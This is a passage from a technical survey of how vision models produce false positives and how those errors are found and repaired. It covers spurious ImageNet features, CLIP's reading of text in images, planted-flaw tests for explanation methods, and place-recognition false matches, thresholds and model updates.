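points to the class score. Here $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$. The values of $\alpha_l(x)$ for all components, plus a constant, add up to exactly the score $f_k(x)$. For the feeder component, $\alpha_l$ plays the role of the 4.0 points in the invented example, except that it is measured from the average hummingbird photograph instead of from zero.

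To decide which components to inspect, they take the 128 that vary most. For each one, they adjust the pixels of a plain grey image, within a small budget, to increase $\alpha_l$. They keep the ten components whose images the classifier most confidently assigns to the class. If the image for a hummingbird component shows a feeder and no bird, but the classifier still confidently labels it a hummingbird, the feature is probably harmful.

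This step needs an adversarially robust model, one trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to the pixels, because an ordinary network would produce meaningless noise. The robust model's accuracy on ImageNet is only 57.4%, whereas many ordinary networks exceed 80%. Its errors therefore matter to people who use more accurate models only if those models make the same errors.

A person then looked at the ten components of each class, along with the five training photographs in which each component was strongest and heatmaps of the regions responsible. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, the list contained 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

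In OpenImages, a separate collection of 9 million pictures, Neuhaus and colleagues found graffiti that the robust model and three ordinary ones all labelled as freight cars, and plants that all four labelled as koalas. The models also labelled some pictures of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although ImageNet has a class for bees. In the invented example the bee won with 5 points, so the real feeder must have had a larger advantage. Many fountains were labelled as fireboats because water jets appear more often in the training photographs of fireboats than in those of fountains.

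This counts as prediction because the labellers marked the features before the researchers collected the photographs. The errors also carry over from the robust model to stronger ones. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the problem lies mainly in the training set, which all these models share.

### How often the feeder wins

It is harder to say how frequent the errors are. For each class shown in detail, the researchers examined the 625 images with the highest $\alpha_l$ among those that the robust model had assigned to the class. They kept an image if the three ordinary models agreed and the object was absent. That left between 77 images (12%), for hummingbirds, and 179 (29%), for freight cars. These percentages aren't false-positive rates, because the 625 images for hummingbirds include real hummingbirds, which the robust model got right, and exclude every feeder that it didn't mistake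 for a hummingbird.

Their larger dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has a similar limitation. It contains 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, and none of the photographs shows the object itself. The researchers accepted a photograph only if at least two of the four models had predicted the object's class. The dataset therefore proves that the errors exist, but 75 random photographs of feeders might produce far fewer of them.

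They measure how well each model separates these photographs from real examples using AUC, the probability that a random test photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher hummingbird probability than a random photograph of the spurious feature. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation. The robust model averaged 0.630 over the 100 classes, and ordinary models trained only on ImageNet ranged from 0.748 to 0.882. Several models trained on much larger collections reached about 0.92. Some of those collections have a separate class for bird feeders, so training on them discourages a model from treating feeders as evidence of hummingbirds.

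A model can have a high AUC and still produce many false positives. Suppose it gives every feeder a 60% probability of being a hummingbird and every real hummingbird 95%. Its AUC is 1, but it labels every feeder as a hummingbird. For a safety case, the share of feeder photographs that the model gets wrong would be more useful than the AUC.

Of the 322 features listed, the 100 in the dataset each had at least 75 confirmed error photographs, so at least 31% of the predictions were right by this measure. The true share could be much higher, because the researchers took only one feature per class and stopped at 100. The number of false alarms can't be calculated from these figures, because a feature outside the dataset may be harmless or may simply not have been selected.

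A search can also miss errors. An earlier one by Singla and Feizi reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes, including hummingbirds. They examined the five single units with the most influence on each class, and these units often responded to the same kind of photograph. With looser criteria, they found more spurious features overall, 630 in 357 classes. The two searches used different models, which explains some of the disagreement. But Neuhaus and colleagues also found the feeder when they applied their method to Singla and Feizi's model. An engineer shouldn't treat either list as complete.

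### Subtracting the feeder

Neuhaus and colleagues also repair the errors, using a method they call SpuFix. It subtracts the positive part of each spurious component from the class score,

$$f_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max(\alpha_l(x), 0)$$

where $S_k$ is the set of spurious components for class $k$. In the invented photograph, the hummingbird score falls from 4.0 to 0 and the rival wins with 3.2. On the robust model, the repair raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and cost 0.6 percentage points of test accuracy. Some of that loss came from photographs that the model had been getting right for the wrong reason, such as pictures of a "balance beam" in which cropping had removed the beam.

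Applying the repair to another model means finding the direction in that model's contributions that best follows $\alpha_l$ over the same training photographs. The two models' embeddings can differ in size. The improvements are smaller in these other models, for example from 0.850 to 0.859 for a vision transformer and from 0.882 to 0.907 for the best ImageNet-only model. The prediction that feeders cause errors transferred well, but the repair transferred only in part, possibly because a single matched direction captures only some of the new model's information about feeders.

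### Where CLIP reads

Text in images is the best-studied cause of false positives. In an example from *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a photograph of a cat has the word "Goose" on it, and CLIP labels it as a goose. Researchers call this a typographic attack when someone adds the text on purpose, but a shop sign or a brand name could have the same effect by accident.

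Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced how text in an image influences CLIP's answer. They pasted the name of a wrong class onto ImageNet photographs and trained two linear probes at every layer. A linear probe is a one-layer classifier trained to predict a piece of information from the model's activations. One probe was trained to predict the object and the other the written word, both from the class token alone.

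In five models of very different sizes, information about the object built up gradually from layer to layer, while information about the word was scarce in the first half of the network and then rose sharply. By the last layer, the probes identified the written word in more than 99% of cases. The increase came from the attention layers, while the MLP blocks between them tended to reduce the information the probes could recover.

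To find the attention heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues added words along the bottom edge of 10,000 photographs that had little or no text. For each head, they calculated the share of the class token's attention to the patches that went to patches with text. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy rose only after these heads.

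Attention alone doesn't prove that a head affects the answer, so they also changed the attention directly. When they forced the selected heads to attend less to the patches and more to the class token itself, the written word had less influence on the answer. Forcing the heads to attend more to the patches gave the word more influence.

### Turning the reading off

Dyslexify, the repair in Hufe and colleagues' work, zeroes the contribution that selected heads make to the class token. It goes through the heads in order of their text score, selects each one whose removal improves performance on images with misleading text, and stops before accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs falls by a full percentage point. It selects at most 10.1% of the heads and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

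On RTA-100, a set of photographs of objects with real written labels, accuracy rose by about 12 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy on ordinary photographs mostly stayed within one point of the original. The largest loss was 1.74 points, on a dataset of aircraft types.

The researchers also tested a model for diagnosing skin lesions that someone else had built from CLIP. Misleading text lowered its accuracy by up to 22 percentage points, and removing the attention heads that read text recovered up to 19.3 points. The researchers had predicted this error from what they knew about CLIP. However, a tester who knew only that CLIP had mistaken an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod could have made the same prediction without knowing about attention heads.

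Żukowska and colleagues repaired the same error at the level of edges between components. They used Vi-CD, their circuit-finding method, on pairs of images with and without misleading text, for 13 words that were effective at fooling CLIP. They then calculated the average direction in which the text shifts the activations at each point of the circuit, and subtracted it while the model was running:

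$$h' = h - s \cdot \max(c, 0)\, v$$

where $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the text direction, $c$ is how strongly $h$ points along it, and $s$ is the strength of the correction. The results below are for strengths that cut the attack's success by about 90%.

| Text added to the image | Images labelled as the written word | Accuracy with the text present | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
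| Large | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Small | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Frame-like overlay | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

For large text, the repair lowers accuracy on clean images by 1.2 points, which seems worthwhile. For the frame-like overlay it lowers accuracy by more than 7 points, so the loss depends on the form of the text. Accuracy with the text present never fully returns to the clean level. With large text it stays at 50.0%, against 55.8% without, so the model no longer labels some images as the written word but still gets them wrong. Random circuits of the same size didn't produce the improvement, which is good evidence that the repair acts on the right part of the network.

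Żukowska and colleagues found that correcting only the early layers works, whereas Hufe and colleagues located the text-reading heads in the later half. Both findings can be right, because the probes looked only at the class token, and the patches may contain information about text long before a later head copies it to that token. Correcting the patches would then remove the information before it is copied. If so, the model reads text in more than one place, and an engineer who checks only the late heads after an update could miss a change in an earlier layer.

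### The 2026 follow-ups

Dyslexify needs labelled images and many trial runs to select its heads. Liu and colleagues replaced this search with random sampling. For each attention head in the last layers, they draw many random directions and calculate whether attending more to the patches with text would strengthen the head's output along them. Heads with unusually high scores are the ones that process text. This takes 1,280 images and less than a minute for each of the five models they tested. When both methods used the same small amount of data, accuracy on images with misleading text was on average 6.1 points higher with random sampling than with Dyslexify.

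A second paper by the same group, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), trains a sparse dictionary for each head. The images that most strongly activate a cat feature resemble each other, while those that most strongly activate a text feature have nothing in common except similar writing, such as a brand name. The average similarity of these images, called the Clarity Score, is therefore low for heads that respond to text. Liu and colleagues can use it to find these heads without labels, and a separate score based on attention to text agrees closely in the late layers.

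Their comparison also includes Defense-Prefix, which trains an extra input vector for CLIP's text side until the model handles misleading text better, without using any knowledge of the mechanism. The figures are accuracies averaged over five models. The first three columns of attacked images are existing benchmarks, and the last is a set the researchers made with an image editor.

| Method | Clean images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited images |
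|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Heads chosen by Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| The same heads, suppressed only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |

Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix perform similarly, each leading on some benchmarks. Knowing the mechanism therefore did not guarantee a better repair, although the newer methods are clearly ahead. The Clarity Score method loses an average of 1.0 point on clean images, but 2.9 points on the largest model. Suppressing a head only when its output is unusually large for a picture without text reduces the 2.9-point loss to 0.4.

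Removing an encoder's text-reading heads helps much less when the encoder is part of a larger system that answers questions about images. When Liu and colleagues did this in seven such systems, accuracy on images with misleading text rose by between 0.01 and 1.73 points. These systems use the encoder's patch tokens as well as, or instead of, a class token, so the text can probably still affect the answer by other routes. Hufe and colleagues mention this as a limit of their own method.

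### What the work on text predicts

Nearly all of this research started from an error known since 2021. The researchers added text to images, looked for the components that responded to it and switched them off. They explained and repaired the error very well, but their results give little evidence of whether the same methods would have found it if it hadn't already been known.

Hufe and colleagues came closer to discovery when they examined the head with the highest text score in the smallest model. It was also active on some ordinary ImageNet photographs, many of which contained watermarks or copyright notices. The head's activity separated images with added text from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.887. A linear classifier trained for the same task scored 1.0, but it had learned what the artificially added text looked like and missed much of the naturally occurring text. The head was therefore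 probably the better text detector, despite its lower score.

Knowing that CLIP reads text in images isn't enough to predict which photographs it will misclassify. Liu and colleagues tested five unmodified models on RTA-100, a set of photographs with misleading written labels, and the models gave the written word as their answer for 31% to 46% of them. Predicting this error for every photograph would therefore have been wrong more than half the time. To predict which photographs fail, one also needs to know how strongly the model responds to the text and to the object, and how the competing classes score.

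### Tests with planted flaws

Researchers can measure discovery properly by planting a flaw in a model and asking someone who doesn't know about it to find it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added the same signal to images of other classes and counted how often the answer changed to the affected class. They classed a model as flawed if this happened in more than 85% of cases and as normal if it happened in fewer than 10%. This count directly measures what the feeder arithmetic is meant to predict.

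They tested heatmaps that mark the influential pixels, a method that measures how much a class depends on a user-chosen concept, and rankings of the training images that most influenced an answer. When the tester knew what to look for, the heatmaps and the concept method could reveal the tag and the stripes but did worse with the blur. When the tester didn't know, none of the methods reliably distinguished flawed models from normal ones. Heatmaps also wrongly suggested that normal models relied on the planted signal.

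In a study with a similar result, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, looked at explanations for a dog classifier and rated whether they would recommend using the classifier. Without a hint about possible shortcuts, none of the explanations helped them spot the flawed models. With a hint, only the concept method helped, and only for visible signals.

Some of these failures occur because a heatmap only shows which parts of a given picture matter. A heatmap of an X-ray without a hospital tag can't point to the tag. The study didn't test circuits or sparse dictionaries, so its result doesn't necessarily apply to them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the conclusion even for ordinary explanations. Its subtitle claims that some of them may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and the paper proposes a way to compare all types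 of explanation on this task.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans of three types. Each linked a trigger in the picture to a wrong answer, and a person could recognise it once it was found. The 16 heatmap-like tools they tried often failed, even when given images that contained the trigger. The benchmark also covers seven methods that generate a picture of what the model responds to, without relying on a dataset. The grey images that Neuhaus and colleagues turned into feeders are of the same kind. With generated images, the tester doesn't need a photograph that contains the trigger, as they would with a heatmap.

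But Neuhaus and colleagues had an easier task in another respect, because their labellers also saw training photographs, in which the feeder was plainly visible next to the bird, and judged for themselves what counted as spurious. Researchers could plant a flaw to measure how many shortcuts labellers overlook. A blurred background would be a hard test, because people may not notice it even when looking straight at it.

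Newer tools automate more of the work. SemanticLens (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025), the source of the Clarity Score, places each component of a model in the embedding space of a model like CLIP, so an engineer can search for components by typing a word such as "watermark". *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) lets a language model run experiments on a vision model, including a search for images that a classifier is likely to get wrong. Both could make it much easier to list suspected shortcuts. The lists may also contain more false alarms, so models with planted flaws, alongside normal models without them, would be a good test for these tools too.

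### Simply looking for the errors

A tester can also look for false positives without examining the model's internals. Neuhaus and colleagues used only pictures that the classifiers had already labelled as hummingbirds, and they used the feeder component only to set the order in which people looked at them. A tester could instead collect every picture labelled "hummingbird" from the same 9 million photographs, look through them in random order and note those without a bird.

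Their labeller spent 45 seconds per class. In that time, a tester who spent two seconds on each picture could view 22 that the classifier had labelled as hummingbirds. If one in ten of those pictures actually showed a feeder or a flower, the tester would see about two and might well guess the pattern. If only one in 200 did, the tester would most likely see none. A comparison could give both people equal hours and count the harmful features each finds and the suspicions that turn out to be wrong.

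Direct search should do best when the collection contains plenty of the relevant pictures, but OpenImages has few photographs of hummingbird feeders, and many of the errors found there were red flowers. To get enough feeders, Neuhaus and colleagues searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for "hummingbird feeder". A tester who had only seen the flowers would have had no particular reason to search for that.

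## How place recognisers work and why they report the wrong place

A robot that photographs a kitchen may need to identify the kind of room or the particular kitchen. A scene classifier identifies the kind of room by choosing from a fixed list of labels such as "kitchen", "street" and "ski resort". To identify the particular kitchen, the robot compares its photograph with stored ones taken at known positions. Scene classifiers go wrong in much the same way as the hummingbird classifier. Errors about particular places are harder to predict from the network alone, because they also depend on which photographs the robot has stored.

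### What the network needs to recognise a ski resort

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 365 scene types of the Places365 dataset. The training labels named only scenes, but the researchers suspected that some units had learned to detect objects.

For each unit, they marked the parts of the test images where its activation was in its top 1%. A separate segmentation model marked where each of 1,825 concepts, such as snow or a head, appeared. They then divided the area where the unit and the concept overlapped by the area that at least one of them covered, and named the unit after the concept with the highest ratio. In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units, they found matches for 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

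They counted any overlap of at least 4% as a match, which is a low bar. The unit they named "airplane" had an overlap of only 9%. However, a simple threshold on its activation separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, so the name is useful even though the outlines fit badly. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two groups, so guessing gives 50%.)

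Bau and colleagues tested whether the network uses these units by setting some of them to zero and measuring how well the network could still tell one scene type from all the others. The four most important units for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left working in the last convolutional layer | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scene types |
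|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other scene types behave similarly. Removing the 20 most important units for a type lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average.

These figures mostly concern missed ski resorts. If the network rarely gives that label to other scenes, 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% about 7%. The list of units still suggests that the network might label a snowy mountain village a ski resort if it has houses and trees but no lifts. As with the bird feeder, the list doesn't show how often this happens. Bau and colleagues show that adversarial attacks, small pixel changes that make the network misclassify an image, can be understood as attacks on a class's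 important units, which makes it more plausible that the same units also cause errors on unaltered images.

An earlier study, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), found that the number of units detecting a kind of object correlated more strongly with the number of scene types the object was most useful for recognising (0.84) than with how common the object was (0.54). Errors are therefore likely when an object that usually identifies one kind of place appears in another, such as an aeroplane in a museum.

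These explanations may not apply to a network with a different architecture. Shi (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Visual Place Recognition*, trained four networks to distinguish photographs of Tokyo from those of Pittsburgh and used heatmaps to find the image regions that each answer relied on. These regions contained things a person could name, but they differed between architectures.

### From a photograph to a position

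*On the Estimation of Image-matching Uncertainty in Visual Place Recognition* (Zaffar, Nan and Kooij, 2024) describes the usual procedure for recognising a particular place. Before the robot starts work, a network $G$ converts each stored photograph $I_i$ into an embedding, or descriptor, $f_i = G(I_i)$. The map consists of these descriptors and the positions $p_i$ where the photographs were taken.

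The same network converts each new photograph $I_q$ into $f_q = G(I_q)$, and the software picks the most similar stored descriptor:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; \cos(f_q, f_i)$$

If this similarity is at or above a threshold $\tau$, the robot accepts the match and takes $p_{i^*}$ as its position. Otherwise it reports no match. In benchmarks, a match often counts as correct if the two positions are within 25 metres of each other.

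In an invented example, a robot photographs a third-floor hospital corridor. The photograph has a similarity of 0.83 with the second-floor corridor, 0.81 with the correct corridor, and 0.35 with the lift lobby. At a threshold of 0.80, the robot reports the wrong floor. A threshold of 0.85 would prevent that error, but the robot would also reject correct matches that score 0.84.

The two corridors are an example of perceptual aliasing, in which two different places look alike to the recogniser. Zaffar and colleagues point out that aliasing depends on the map as well as the image. A photograph that is mostly sky could match many locations on an outdoor map, but in a building with a single open-air patio, the sky identifies the place. An engineer can therefore create a new false positive by adding the second-floor corridor to the map, without changing the network's weights or any circuit found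 in the network.

False matches are especially harmful when a robot builds its own map. The robot estimates its position by adding up small movements, so its error grows as it travels. When it recognises a place it has visited before, mapping software uses the match, called a loop closure, to correct the route in between. If the match is false, the software places two different corridors at the same spot on the map and distorts the route between them to fit. The robot then saves new photographs with wrong positions, so later matches to those photographs also give wrong positions. A missed match is usually less serious, because the robot may get another chance to recognise the place.

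### Features that make places look alike

Some of the confusion comes from simple features in the early layers, such as textures that look different at night or appear in many places. Hausler, Jacobson and Milford (2019), in *Filter Early, Match Late*, looked for harmful feature maps (a feature map is the output of one filter) in HybridNet, a convolutional network for place recognition. Their calibration sets each contained two photographs of one place at different times and five photographs of other places. They switched off each feature map $j$ in turn, ran the rest of the network and calculated

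$$D(j) = \text{average distance to the other places} - \text{distance to the same place}$$

A large $D(j)$ means the network separates places well without map $j$. They removed the four maps with the largest values, repeated this until half the maps were gone, and then returned to the selection with the largest gap. To avoid fitting the filter to one photograph, they ultimately removed only the maps selected for removal in at least 66% of the calibration sets. On average, this removed about a quarter of the layer.

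Across three datasets, filtering an early layer improved the average F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted matches that are correct) with recall (the share of possible correct matches that the system accepts). In another test, removing the same number of maps at random gave worse results than removing none, which is good causal evidence that the choice of maps matters. But the F1 score doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from fewer false matches, and Hausler and colleagues selected the maps by their effect without identifying what each one responded to. They also tuned the filter to the surroundings where the robot would work, so an engineer can't assume the same maps are harmful elsewhere.

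Keetha, Milford and Garg (2021), in *A Hierarchical Dual Model of Environment- and Place-Specific Utility*, found causes that a person can name. Their recogniser sorts the parts of each image into 16 clusters of similar-looking content. For each cluster $K$, they calculated how much its summary $V_K$ differs between places:

$$U_K = \text{average of } \lVert V_K(a) - V_K(n) \rVert \text{ over pairs of different places } a, n$$

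If this value is low, the cluster looks much the same everywhere and can make places hard to tell apart. One low-value cluster in a Berlin dataset contained white walls with grids of windows, and one in Oxford contained large patches of road.

The clearest case is Nordland, a set of videos from a 728-kilometre train journey through Norway in different seasons. Every image has a small watermark in the top right corner. SuperPoint, a network that finds and compares small distinctive points, often matched the watermark in one image with the watermark in another. Such matches count as evidence that two images show the same place, although the watermark is the same along the entire route. Keetha and colleagues' calculation, which used only the stored images, put the watermark in a low-value cluster of text-like content. They concede that the watermark would be trivial to filter out by hand, and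 they don't say how many wrong positions it caused.

They then pasted one traffic sign into every fiftieth, every tenth, every fourth or every image of an Oxford route. The calculation ranked the sign among the most useful features when it was rare, and last when it was in every image. A description of the network that includes "responds to traffic signs" is correct in both cases, but predicting a false match also requires the map.

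Ignoring low-value clusters raised SuperPoint's Recall@1, the share of photographs whose best match was correct, from 46.1% to 50.4% in Berlin, from 72.1% to 74.1% in Oxford, and from 15.0% to 16.1% on Nordland. With a stronger matching method, Recall@1 rose by 1.4 percentage points in Berlin but fell slightly on the other two datasets. On all three datasets, keeping only broad categories that people consider useful, such as buildings, vegetation and roads, gave worse results than using everything. Knowing that a recogniser relies on buildings is therefore not enough to predict its errors, since windows may mislead it while other parts of the same building help.

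Newer recognisers often build on DINOv2, the vision transformer for which Fel and colleagues trained sparse dictionaries. Lu, Lan and colleagues (2024) write in *CricaVPR* that features from such pre-trained models tend to miss some distinctive backgrounds and can be disturbed by moving objects in the foreground. A passing bus, for example, is useful for describing a photograph but not for recognising the street. Lu and colleagues freeze DINOv2's weights and train small additional modules in every transformer block. These modules change the later activations, as learned prompts among the image patches do, so a dictionary trained on the original DINOv2 may no longer fit.

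None of these studies traces a circuit from the pixels to a false match. The circuit-finding method Vi-CD could perhaps be adapted to do this by measuring, instead of a class score, the similarity between photographs of two places that the recogniser confuses. If removing an edge lowered that similarity but not the similarity of correct pairs, the edge might contribute to the false match.

### What retraining does to the map and the threshold

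Retraining a place recogniser causes a problem that retraining a classifier with fixed labels doesn't, because the map still contains descriptors from the old network. In a simplified case with two numbers per descriptor, the old network might give a certain bridge the descriptor $(1, 0)$ and the new one might give it $(0, 1)$. Even if each network always gives the bridge the same descriptor, the similarity between the old and new descriptors is zero, so a robot that uses the new network with the old map won't recognise the bridge.

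The simplest solution is to run every stored photograph through the new network. This takes time for a large map, and it is impossible if the operator kept only the descriptors to save space or protect privacy.

A new map doesn't correct the threshold. In another invented example, a tester has 100,000 pairs of photographs that show different places. The old network gives 0.1% of them a similarity above the threshold of 0.80, which makes 100 false matches. The new network gives all pairs somewhat higher similarities but keeps them in the same order. Now 0.4% of the different-place pairs exceed 0.80, which makes 400 false matches. Recall@1 doesn't change, because it depends only on which stored photograph ranks first, so a team that checked only Recall@1 would conclude that the update was harmless.

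In this case, the features that distinguish places still work. Raising the threshold to, say, 0.86 would bring false matches back to 100 and keep the same correct matches as before. If the 300 extra pairs instead all showed white walls with windows, and had moved ahead of correct matches in the ranking, no threshold could restore the old performance. A mechanistic analysis could help distinguish these cases, but so could looking at the 300 pairs.

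Backward-compatible descriptors avoid the need to rebuild the map. During training, engineers add a second term to the new network's loss,

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{compat}}$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ rewards telling places apart and $L_{\text{compat}}$ rewards placing each photograph close to the old descriptors of the same place and far from those of other places. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much compatibility matters. The usual goal is that new photographs match the old map at least as well as the old network's did.

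The old map limits how much such an update can help. If the old network gave both hospital corridors the descriptor $(0.6, 0.8)$, any new descriptor has the same similarity to both. The new network may have learned to read the floor number on the wall, but the robot can't use it to tell the corridors apart until someone replaces the stored descriptors. Compatibility doesn't guarantee that the distribution of scores stays the same, so engineers still have to check the threshold.

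### Choosing the threshold by rank

Engineers can deal with some of these errors without examining the network's internals. In the invented example, 99.9% of different-place pairs scored below the old threshold of 0.80. Engineers can find the right threshold for the new network by looking up the score that 99.9% of its different-place pairs fall below.

Rajani, Milford and Fischer (2026), in *Quantile Transfer for Reliable Operating Point Selection in Visual Place Recognition*, use this idea to adapt thresholds to new surroundings. They start with a short stretch of route where they know the correct matches, and find the threshold $\tau_{\text{cal}}$ that gives the best recall at a required precision. They convert it into a quantile, which is the share of calibration scores at or below it, and find the score with the same rank on the new route:

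$$Q = \Pr[s_{\text{cal}} \le \tau_{\text{cal}}], \qquad \tau_{\text{new}} = F_{\text{new}}^{-1}(Q)$$

Here $F_{\text{new}}^{-1}$ gives the score at a given rank. For each new photograph, the method takes the median of the quantiles obtained from the calibration photographs with the most similar pattern of scores.

Rajani and colleagues tested seven recognisers on three datasets, using the first 10% of each route for calibration. They compared their method with an earlier one that fits a normal distribution to the scores and treats correct matches as outliers. Their error measure combines lost recall with failures to reach the required precision. When they required 100% precision, this error fell by about 2.5% to 26% on average, depending on the route.

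In one Nordland example with 285 photographs, the earlier method accepted 247 correct matches and 38 wrong ones. Quantile transfer accepted 57 correct matches and no wrong ones, while the best possible threshold would have accepted 72. The robot avoids 38 errors but loses 190 correct matches. This is sensible if one false loop closure can ruin its map, but less so if it needs frequent position updates. In other examples, quantile transfer set the threshold too low and accepted wrong matches.

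These tests changed the surroundings while each network stayed fixed, so they don't measure threshold drift after retraining. The method should work well when an update shifts the scores without reordering them. If an update makes the network confuse places it previously told apart, the same quantile can give lower precision, and engineers would need new labelled examples to detect the drop.

### Estimating which matches to distrust

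A robot can also calculate a separate uncertainty score for each match. Zaffar and colleagues compared several ways to do this on six datasets. They scored each one by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR), which summarises how well it separates correct from wrong matches across all thresholds. The table gives the average AUC-PR and the time per photograph for some of the methods.

| Method | Basis of the score | AUC-PR | Time |
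|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Distance between the two descriptors | 0.69 | 0.05 ms |
| STUN | A network trained to predict uncertainty from the photograph | 0.54 | 0.10 ms |
| SUE | How far apart the best matches are on the map | 0.77 | 1.08 ms |
| SuperPoint | Whether small details line up geometrically | 0.87 | 848 ms |
| DELF | The same, with a different detector | 0.93 | 1,587 ms |

Zaffar and colleagues' method, SUE, addresses aliasing directly. It takes the ten most similar stored photographs and measures how widely their positions are spread, giving more weight to closer matches. If the best matches for a corridor come from three different floors, the spread is large and the robot should treat the match as doubtful. STUN did worse than plain distance, probably because it learns from its training data which images are ambiguous and has no information about the current map, where a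 wall that would be ambiguous in another city may be unique.

SUE could be a useful check after an update because the positions on the map stay the same. However, its weights depend on the distances between descriptors, which the update changes, so it may need retuning. Zaffar and colleagues report that SUE also works with a different recogniser, CosPlace.

### Auditing matches with a second model

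In *Breaking Déjà Vu*, Waheed, Milford and colleagues (2026) give the new photograph and the recogniser's best match to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. They prompt the model to compare permanent structures, ignore traffic and weather, and assume that the places differ unless there is strong evidence that they match. This check needs no threshold and no access to the recogniser's internals.

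One study used four vision-language models to accept or reject matches from five place recognisers on six datasets. The two best models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, raised average precision from about 75% to 91%. Recall@1 fell by only about one percentage point, because they rejected few correct matches. They accepted 79% of all matches on average, including 29% of the wrong ones.

If that 29% applied to the invented update, the audit would reduce the 400 false matches to 116, slightly more than the old network produced without an audit. The real figure could be higher, because Waheed and colleagues audited every best match, whereas the 400 had already passed a similarity threshold. On Pittsburgh photographs, which contain many repetitive buildings, the two models accepted 59% and 65% of the wrong matches, which suggests that aliasing is hard for them too.

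Waheed and colleagues also criticise AUC-PR. If 92% of a recogniser's best matches are correct, a check that accepts nearly everything scores about 0.92 while stopping almost no errors. They found that SUE, at its selected threshold, accepted between 97% and 100% of wrong matches. Much of the apparent contradiction with Zaffar and colleagues' result comes from how Waheed and colleagues chose the threshold. They maximised a combination of precision and the share of matches accepted, and when 92% of matches are already correct, accepting everything comes close to that maximum. A rule that penalised false acceptances would have picked a stricter threshold. Their curves over all thresholds are a fairer comparison, and the audit still does better on them. On three of the datasets, the share of accepted matches that were wrong was roughly two to six times lower with the best models than with the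 strongest conventional methods.

The audit takes 1.85 seconds per photograph with GPT-4.1 and 6.93 with Gemini, so it suits building maps after a trip better than steering during one. Retraining the recogniser doesn't change the auditor, which is an advantage over runtime monitors built on internal features. But Waheed and colleagues, who ran their tests in March 2026, warn that the companies behind GPT-4.1 and Gemini can alter the models under the same names. An operator can avoid this by running a fixed open-weight model, though the smaller of the two they tested accepted only 1% of matches on Nordland, often because it treated snow as evidence of a different place.

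## How an updated model can improve overall and still get worse on particular images

In the hypothetical update of the place recogniser, false matches quadrupled while Recall@1 stayed the same. Averages can also hide losses in an image classifier, even without a map or threshold, because the new model corrects some of the old model's mistakes but makes new ones.

### Counting the losses

Suppose an old classifier gets 8,000 of 10,000 test images right and its replacement gets 8,200. Accuracy has risen by two percentage points. The new model may have corrected 200 mistakes and made no new ones, or it may have corrected 600 and made 400. An image that goes from wrong to right is a positive flip, and one that goes from right to wrong is a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of negative flips among all test images:

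$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\hat y_i^{\,\text{old}} = y_i \ \text{and}\ \hat y_i^{\,\text{new}} \neq y_i\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of test images, $y_i$ is the correct label of image $i$, $\hat y_i^{\,\text{old}}$ and $\hat y_i^{\,\text{new}}$ are the old and new models' answers, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With 400 negative flips, the rate is 4%, twice the gain in accuracy.

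A classifier with a fixed list of labels assigns one to every image, so every negative flip is also a false positive for the class the new model wrongly assigns. If 30 of the 400 images show red flowers that the new model labels "hummingbird", the hummingbird class has 30 new false positives.

Studies use different denominators for this rate. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), a study of language models, divides by the number of inputs that the old model got right, which would make the rate in this example 400/8,000, or 5%. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) adapts the measure to a model that learns to decline questions, counting a correct answer that the model now withholds as a loss. A runtime monitor that rejects doubtful outputs can cause the same kind of loss.

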